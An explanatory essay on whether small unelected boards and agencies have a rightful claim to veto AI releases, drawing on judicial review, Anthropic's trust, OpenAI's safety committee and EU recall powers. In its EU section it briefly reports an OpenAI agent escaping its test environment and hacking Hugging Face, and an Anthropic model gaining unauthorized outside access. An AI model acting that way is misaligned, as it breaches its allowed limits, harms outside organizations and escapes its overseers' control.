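# The legitimacy of small unelected bodies that decide on AI safety

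## What the question is, and what judicial review has to do with it

The legitimacy of AI safety vetoes is a problem in political and constitutional theory. A few people whom no voter chose may be able to decide whether a company trains or releases an AI system that could harm everyone. What gives them the right to decide? The problem arises for private groups, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees who elect a majority of the board of the AI company Anthropic) and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (which can halt OpenAI's model releases). It also arises for existing and proposed public agencies with similar powers. A safety body is any small unelected group, private or public, with power to delay, stop or set conditions on an AI system for safety reasons, or to choose the people who have that power.

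Where no safety body steps in, company executives decide. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, says that private firms make many of the most consequential choices, such as what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei described the delay as the company's own initiative and not a response to any incident.

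In a 2025 interview with CBS News, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

### Civilization-scale decisions and vetoes

A civilization-scale decision is one whose worst outcome would harm most of humanity and would be impossible to undo. Training a system that its makers cannot control, or releasing one that helps a stranger build a biological weapon, might meet both conditions. A chatbot that gives millions of people bad tax advice does not, because the company can correct it, and neither does a factory explosion, because the harm is local even though it is permanent for the victims.

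The definition is based on the worst possible outcome, so a decision can qualify even if disaster is improbable. The probability is disputed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, that the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade is above ten per cent. That is one researcher's judgment, not a measurement. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on choices, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

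A power to correct a decision afterwards is worth little if the decision is irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that meaningful control over such a decision exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become permanent. They separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find no structure that connects the three. Companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can check and warn but cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate, but only within their borders. A safety body is one way to give people other than the builders some authority to stop.

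That authority is usually a veto, the power to stop or delay a decision that others have made without the power to replace it. For example, a committee has a veto if it can block a release but can't tell the company what to build instead. Anthropic's six-week delay was not a veto in this sense, because the company that postponed the training had also planned it. Some safety bodies have more than a veto. Trustees who choose directors can influence everything a company does, and a body that sets sufficiently detailed conditions on a release can end up designing the product.

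### Legal power, legitimacy and being right

People often call a decision "illegitimate" when they mean that it was unlawful, unpopular or wrong, which are different complaints. Legal power is what a law, charter or contract authorizes a body to do. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide, which gives others reason to comply even when they disagree. A body has perceived legitimacy when the people affected accept its authority as rightful, whether or not they are correct. The constitutional scholar Richard Fallon draws much the same distinction for courts between legal, moral and sociological legitimacy. In *Author's Response*, Fallon (2020) gives the extreme example of the Nazi regime, which may have had considerable sociological legitimacy in 1930s Germany but had no moral legitimacy.

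To see how the three can differ, suppose a company's charter lets a committee of five stop any release, and the committee stops a new medical model. The charter is valid, so the committee has the legal power to do this. The public admires the members and accepts their decision, so the committee also has perceived legitimacy. But all five own shares in a rival company and none of them opened the test results, so on any plausible account they lack normative legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for others. After a newspaper reports this, the company replaces them with careful people who own no such shares and read everything. The new committee has the same legal power and a much better claim to normative legitimacy, though that claim may still fall short. But the public no longer trusts the committee, so it has lost its perceived legitimacy.

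If the medical model had a flaw that would have killed patients, the first committee was correct to stop it, but only by luck, and it still had no right to make the decision. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005), an introduction for law students, makes the same point with a judge who settles a lawsuit by tossing a coin. Even if the coin favours the party who would have won a fair trial, the judgment is illegitimate. Conversely, a body with every right to decide will sometimes decide badly.

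Why should anyone comply with a decision they think mistaken? One answer is that an instruction from a legitimate authority is itself a reason to act. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarizes, a teacher who sets homework expects the instruction itself to give the students a reason to do it. An authority is effective if people act on such instructions, but it is legitimate only if the instructions really do change what they have reason to do. Fallon adds a practical consideration. No court can be expected to rule correctly every time, so a society that respected only correct rulings would have no way to settle its disagreements. Respect for the body that decides is a more attainable standard.

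The same consideration applies to AI. If a safety body permanently stops a system, nobody finds out what that system would have done. Critics and supporters of the veto may never learn who was right, so they will have to judge it largely by who made the decision and how.

People disagree about what gives someone the right to decide. The Legal Theory Lexicon describes several candidates, including democratic procedure, legal authorization and the reliability of the process in reaching good results, and these can conflict. President Truman had clearly won the 1948 election, but when he ordered the seizure of the American steel mills during the Korean War, many doubted that the law allowed it. Judges, by contrast, may have clear legal authority but weak democratic credentials, so the long argument about courts is a useful place to begin.

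### What a court does when it strikes down a statute

Judicial review is the power of courts to refuse to apply, or to strike down, laws that conflict with a constitution. It usually begins with an ordinary dispute. One side relies on a statute, and the other replies that the constitution did not permit the legislature to pass it. If the court agrees, it decides the case without applying the statute. Later courts follow that decision, so the statute no longer has any practical effect, even if it is never repealed. Some European courts can also annul the statute itself.

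The classic American case is *Marbury v. Madison*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1803. In the last hours of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury justice of the peace, but nobody delivered the signed commission, and the next administration refused to hand it over. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order its delivery. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020) recounts, Chief Justice John Marshall held that Marbury was entitled to the post, but that the statute letting him bring his request directly to the Court gave it a power the Constitution had not given it. Congress could not do that, Marshall reasoned, so that part of the statute was void and Marbury lost. The Constitution does not explicitly mention judicial review. Marshall inferred it from the fact that the Constitution is written. He argued that writing down limits on a legislature is pointless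 if the legislature may exceed them whenever it likes.

Alexander Hamilton had made the democratic version of this argument in *The Federalist 78* in 1788. He wrote that legislators are the people's deputies and the constitution is the people's own instruction to them, so a judge who sets aside an unconstitutional statute prefers "the intention of the people to the intention of their agents". An anonymous opponent writing as "Brutus" had warned against the same power a few months earlier. Brutus argued that if judges have the last word on what the constitution means, the legislature's powers are whatever the judges take them to be, and no one can correct the judges.

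Supporters of democracy have worried about this ever since. In 2003 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled that limiting marriage to a man and a woman violated the state constitution. Many people welcomed the result, as many had welcomed the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. But between 1880 and 1935 American courts used the same power to strike down about 170 labor statutes. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, a leading critic of the practice, sets aside which results were good and focuses on who has the final say (*The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, 2006). In the 1960s the British Parliament settled abortion, homosexuality and capital punishment by debate and vote. In the United States voters and their representatives can take up such questions too, but if someone brings the matter to court, the view of a majority of the judges prevails. The constitutional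 scholar Alexander Bickel called this the counter-majoritarian difficulty.

Countries differ in whether judges have the last word. Under strong-form review, as in the United States, the legislature cannot overturn the court's decision by an ordinary vote, while under weak-form review it can. British courts, for example, may declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute remains in force, and ministers can then use a faster procedure to amend it if they choose. Canadian legislatures may pass a statute "notwithstanding" most of the rights in the Canadian Charter, which looks like weak-form review, but they do it so seldom that Waldron classes Canada's system as strong-form.

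### Likenesses between courts and safety bodies

The United States Supreme Court has only nine justices, and the trusts and committees at AI companies are no larger. The members of all these bodies are appointed. Federal judges have at least an indirect link to the voters, because an elected president nominates them and an elected Senate confirms them. A member of a safety body may be appointed by a government, a company or the other members.

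Courts and AI safety bodies also both depend on insulation from people who want a different answer. Hamilton defended permanent tenure for judges because, he argued, a judge who needs reappointment will try to please whoever controls it. The same reasoning applies to a safety body, although the pressure on it is more often commercial than electoral, since a release may be worth a great deal of money to a company's investors and employees. In both cases, whatever shields decision-makers from improper pressure also shields them from people with a fair complaint.

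The last similarity is that courts and AI safety bodies can do little except say no. Hamilton thought courts the least dangerous branch because they command neither the army nor the budget, "can take no active resolution whatever", and need the executive to carry out their judgments. Similarly, a safety body with only a veto cannot train or sell a model, and it relies on the company's managers or a government to obey. The similarity is weaker for bodies that choose directors or write detailed conditions.

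### Differences that matter

A court applies a public constitution. Hamilton's defense depends on this, because judges can claim to enforce the people's will only if the people have put it in writing. A safety body often has no such agreed text. A public agency at least has the statute that created it, but a private body may have only a mission statement, or principles that a company drafted for itself. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) grants that this document is admirably transparent, but argues that transparency does not amount to democratic authorization, and that no democratic body yet has the authority to settle the principles that govern AI behavior.

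Meta's Oversight Board, a group of 20 outside experts who review the company's decisions about which posts to leave up or take down, is an intermediate case. In a podcast discussion, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the board, compared its work to judicial review. In his analogy, Meta's own rules are like statutes, and international human rights law is like a constitution that the company cannot rewrite. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who has followed the board since its creation, replied that bodies such as Anthropic's trust are concerned less with anyone's right to speak than with the safety of humanity. A safety body would therefore get less help from human rights law, which offers a good deal of guidance on when to remove a post but much less on how large a chance of catastrophe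 is acceptable.

This contrast is limited, however, because constitutions are vague and constrain judges imperfectly. Fallon traces the familiar disagreements among Supreme Court justices to real gaps in their shared rules for interpreting the Constitution. Still, some safety bodies have hardly any text to constrain them.

Courts and safety bodies also act at different times. An American court reviews a law after it has passed, sometimes decades later, and in the context of a particular dispute. A safety body has to act before a model is released, when the harm is still a forecast. Some constitutional courts do examine bills before enactment, but Waldron doubts that this is always judicial review, since a court that forms the final stage of lawmaking works more like a senate. A safety body also tends to act before any law exists on the matter. A court that strikes down a statute overrules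 a decision the majority has already made, but a safety body may stop a model when the legislature has decided nothing either way.

Finally, a court is a public institution, while some safety bodies are private. Public law establishes a court and sets its powers and its judges' pay. A company creates a private safety body, usually pays for it, and may be able to redesign it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a four-step scale for the legitimacy of AI governance arrangements, from "strong" to "failing". An arrangement is "failing" if private actors exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorization and without answering to the people affected. A private committee with the final word on a decision that affects all of civilization could easily fit that description, and so could the executives whose decision it stops. Unlike a court that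 strikes down an elected legislature's statute, a private safety body overrules managers who were not elected either.

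## Private boards that can halt AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a small private body some power over their most capable models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but cannot itself stop a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release but does not choose who runs the company.

### Why Anthropic created a trust

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as a way to fill a gap in company law. Shareholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can bargain for terms that protect them, but the general public has no contract with the company, although an AI disaster could harm them as much as anyone.

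Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets directors consider the public, but it gives nobody outside the company a way to replace directors who don't. Anthropic therefore created a trust to serve as what it called a different kind of stockholder. The trust holds a special share with no claim on profits, and the trustees must use its votes to serve the company's stated purpose.

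*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, traces it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had incentives to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above all else.

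The company called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. Noah Feldman, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, helped look for weaknesses in the design. He had earlier proposed the idea that became Meta's Oversight Board.

### Who the trustees are and who chooses them

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust had four members and one vacancy. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the members' backgrounds. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

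None of the four trustees comes from AI safety research. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Only Shah remains from that group. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the preliminary prospectus of October 2026 that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. A former central banker probably knows a good deal about sticking to an unpopular decision, but trustees with these backgrounds would need other people to tell them whether a model's test results are alarming.

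Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own colleagues and successors. They appoint by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Management therefore learns of appointments in advance, though Daniela Amodei cannot use the notice to block them. No voter or public official has any part in choosing trustees.

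*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the vacancy opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, but a rule against owning shares protects their independence less if the company can offer them senior jobs. The move is not evidence that Cuéllar decided anything improperly while on the trust. Judges also leave the bench for private work, but their potential employers are not usually the one party they were appointed to supervise.

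### What the trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them. It has had the right to four seats since February 2026, although Zinner notes that one of them requires additional approval. The directors supervise the executives, who decide which models to train and when to release them. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with others who agreed.

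This makes the trust's influence indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, but the trust could do so only through the directors.

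The trust is entitled to advance notice of some decisions. The pseudonymous writer loops, who examined the company's charter shortly before the stock market listing, gives two examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). Anthropic must notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and before a majority of its shares changes hands. The notice is probably meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors. Without it, they might not learn that a model had left the company until nobody could get it back.

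The trust's right to elect a majority of the board also gives it less power while one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026 it had three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investors' representative, so the board could split three to three, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust's appointees could not outvote the others during the vacancy, which the trustees could have ended at any time by filling the seat.

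The directors closest to safety questions are Narasimhan and Liddell, who made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. The trust appears to have appointed both, though loops infers this about Liddell because no other group of shareholders could have appointed him. If the trustees' choices affect what happens to a particular model, this committee is one of the likelier ways that would happen.

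### Who can overrule the trustees

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes. It called this structure "novel" in its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The structure separates the right to choose most directors, the right to decide other shareholder questions, and the right to a share of the profits.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
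|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
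| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Ordinary investors have very little control. The founders can win any general vote alone, and issuing more stock does not dilute their 50.1 per cent. If most of them cannot agree on a vote, their votes are split in the same proportion as those of the ordinary shares. They lose the 50.1 per cent once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. After that, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could become much more powerful when the founders leave.

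In 2023, however, Anthropic disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would increase as the trust gained power. The company said it allowed this because nobody gets an experimental structure right at the first attempt. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, and so had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter, which loops later read, contained no such override and required the trustees' consent to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. The override therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026.

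The Financial Times has reported that amending Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would take a majority of 85 per cent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page on the automatically compiled reference site Longterm Wiki, gives the same figure, but the site checked it months before the stock market listing. Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus suggests a different rule, under which the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The 85 per cent figure may therefore be out of date.

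On either account, the founders' votes are essential. Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent of the general vote. Ordinary shareholders together have only 49.9 per cent, so they would need the founders to join them, and even then about 70 per cent of the ordinary votes would have to go the same way. If the founders need only the employees' support, outside investors may not matter. Either way, the trust is well protected from an investor who wants faster releases, but much less protected from the people who run the company, whose decisions it exists to check.

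Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust's special share would cease to exist or pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But nobody could replace them for ignoring their duty to consider the public, which is the situation the trust was meant to improve.

### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

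A board can have full legal authority and still be unable to use it. In 2023 a nonprofit board that did not answer to shareholders controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

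Pressure from employees and Microsoft, rather than a court or shareholder vote, reversed Altman's dismissal. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. If the directors had insisted, they might have kept control of a company with almost no staff. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the people whose cooperation it needed did not see it as legitimate, and its short, vague public explanation did little to change that.

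The directors may have had good reasons for removing Altman. An outside law firm later examined the events and found that trust between him and the board had broken down. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, according to the same summary, so the crisis did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But a board that tried to do so might face the same pressure, especially if the model was worth a great deal to the company's employees and investors.

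Anthropic's structure would not remove this pressure. Its trustees could lawfully elect four directors who then dismissed Dario Amodei, and its employees could respond as OpenAI's did. The largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, held about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's stock after the offering. They have no ordinary votes, but Microsoft did not need votes to put pressure on OpenAI. Suppliers' contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, almost all for computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due within a year. A director who votes for a long halt would have to consider how the company would keep paying its bills.

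### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board.

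The reorganization gave the committee a firmer legal basis. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the plan in court but instead reached agreements with OpenAI that set conditions. Under these agreements, the committee is part of the foundation's board and can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model that the company would otherwise be free to release.

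OpenAI's committee has a full veto. It also has a link to elected government that Anthropic's trust lacks, because voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, who negotiated the conditions and can object if OpenAI breaks them. The link is weak, since the attorneys general did not choose the committee's members, and a model that OpenAI releases affects people far beyond those two states.

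Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays. That is better evidence of influence than a written power that nobody has ever used, but two requests are hard to interpret. The company may usually fix problems before they reach the committee because it knows the committee could object, or the committee may seldom object. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the members saw, what they asked for and how the company responded, including when they let a release go ahead.

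Critics doubt that the committee is equipped for the job. Its members work part-time and have no staff, so they depend largely on the company for the test results they are supposed to assess. Judges also rely on evidence from others, but in a lawsuit each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Inside a company, most of the people who prepare the evidence work for the side that wants to release the model.

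The critics also complain that the two boards overlap. In October 2025 Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The other members of the committee might therefore approve a commercial plan as company directors and then have to decide, as committee members, whether to stop it. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. A second such director would make it easier for Kolter to disagree with the rest, but most of the overlap would remain.

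OpenAI had a security incident in July 2026. An assessment of the committee depends largely on what its members knew about the incident and when. They had a chance to use their powers if they learned of it promptly and could question the staff involved. But if they found out only when executives chose to tell them, their power to halt a release, however broad it looks in the agreements, was of little use in that case.

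### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an investor override

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter call bodies of this kind mission guardians and compare them with the independent directors of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it kept responsibility for finance and operations but agreed to leave the brand with an independent board that would look after the brand's social mission. The independent directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

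The two sides clashed openly over Israel. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would continue the sales. The independent directors sued, failed to get a court to block the deal while the case went on, and later settled. They sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped the company from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza.

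Supporters of mission guardians can see the dispute as a warning that an owner will bypass the guardians once a decision becomes expensive. Investors can see it as a warning about the guardians themselves, because directors who owned none of the business and chose their own successors took a position on a bitter political conflict, and other people bore much of the cost. If an AI safety body did the same, shareholders could not vote it out. Its members might also interpret a broad mission, such as benefiting humanity, in ways the company's founders and investors never intended.

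Fried and Reiter argue for an investor override, which would let shareholders reverse the guardians' decisions or remove them. An override can make guardians more acceptable to investors, who might otherwise refuse to finance the company. It also gives shareholders a remedy if the guardians become careless or pursue a private cause. A high voting threshold would prevent investors from using the override every time a delay reduced their profits. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for letting large supermajorities change the trust.

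The objection to an override of this kind is that it gives investors the last word. A safety body is most useful when halting a model would cost the company's owners a great deal, which is also when they have the strongest reason to overrule it. A high voting threshold helps only if shareholders disagree, and nearly all of them might vote to overrule a halt that threatened the company's survival. Most of the people who would bear the risk of a catastrophe own no shares, so they would have no vote.

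The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is also imperfect, because an override that restores a halted AI release is more dangerous than one that restores the sale of ice cream. An ice cream company can reverse a mistaken decision to stop or allow sales. An AI company may be able to reverse a mistaken delay, though with heavy losses, but it cannot reverse a release that causes a catastrophe. This does not mean that nobody should be able to overrule a safety body, but that power might need to belong to people other than the investors, or its holders might have to wait long enough for others to examine the reasons for the halt.

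### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining shows that a company can slow down without a safety body ordering it to. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicated in its October prospectus that it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, because most such measures had to apply across the industry. It was willing, however, to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its competitors. By the end of November, its shares had begun trading and Dario Amodei had announced the delay, which was a change of position at least for this model.

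The company made the decision to delay. The trust could not have ordered it, because it has no authority over strategy or daily management. The known examples of decisions that require advance notice to the trustees do not include a change to a training schedule. The trustees may have advised the company privately, or the directors they elected may have pressed for the delay or approved it, but Amodei's description of the delay as the company's own does not establish that either group took part.

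The trust could still have influenced the decision indirectly. Executives who know that outsiders chose most of the board may be more willing to accept a costly delay, and may expect less trouble from directors when they propose one. But founders who control the general shareholder vote and already wanted to slow down could have made the same decision. The published rules did not require Anthropic to get the trustees' consent before postponing the training, and they do not require it before the training starts.

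## Public agencies that can halt AI models, existing and proposed

The European Commission can make a company take an AI model off the European market. No US federal agency has a power specifically for this, although Anthropic's chief executive and others have asked Congress to create one.

### How the European Union can recall a model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks and that other companies build products on. The most capable ones count as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, a case can go through four steps:

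1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and other information about the model.
2. If the answers do not show whether the provider is following the rules, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.
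3. The Commission can tell the provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.
4. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

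The measures in the third step are worded as a "request", so a company's main legal reason to obey is the fine. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is perhaps less than the company would lose by taking its best model off the market for several months.

The Act is vague about when the Commission may recall a model. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the Act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". This gives the Commission considerable discretion over its strongest power, subject to review by the EU's courts.

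A scientific panel advises the AI Office. The Commission selects the panel's members for their technical knowledge, and they must be independent of AI providers. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers to investigate, and it must inform the AI Board before using them.

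Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both have worked on AI risk for years, so the panel has expertise that Anthropic's trustees mostly lack. But the trustees can replace a majority of the company's directors, while the panel can only ask someone else to act.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), or on 1 September, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*), who reports more than 30 recipients.

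In September a journalist asked the European Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

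The office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. These requests belong to the first of the four steps, and a recall would still be far off.

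Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its rules apply to providers who place models on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent was still being tested. The same difficulty could arise in the most dangerous cases. A company might lose control of a model during training, or use it privately to build a more powerful one, before it offers anything to European customers. A recall also comes too late if someone has already copied the model, and it does not stop the company from selling the model elsewhere.

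The Commission is still writing its procedures. Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) would give it five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the evidence in the Commission's file only through outside advisers. Long deadlines help investigators with complicated cases, but a fine imposed several years later can only deter.

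### What US agencies can do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI can sign voluntary agreements with AI companies, test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, publish its findings and help develop standards. It has no authority to demand access to a model, set binding conditions or stop a release, and companies can legally decline to work with it.

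President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not mention CAISI, and it lists the head of CAISI's parent institute only among the officials to consult.

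If the government's testers found something alarming, they could warn the company and press it to wait, but the order gives them no power to force it to. The order also prohibits using this part of it to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats this. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

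In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It is also voluntary, and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by the companies' own boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". The accord therefore relies on private boards like those at Anthropic and OpenAI and puts no public body above them.

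The existing public bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Who appoints its members or head | Who can dismiss them | What can trigger a halt | Who can reverse a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | National governments propose commissioners and the European Parliament approves them | The Parliament, which can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote | A breach of the rules or a serious risk | The Commission or the EU's courts |
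| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The Commission | It cannot halt a model, only send an alert | The Commission may decline to act on an alert |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | It cannot halt a model | Not applicable |
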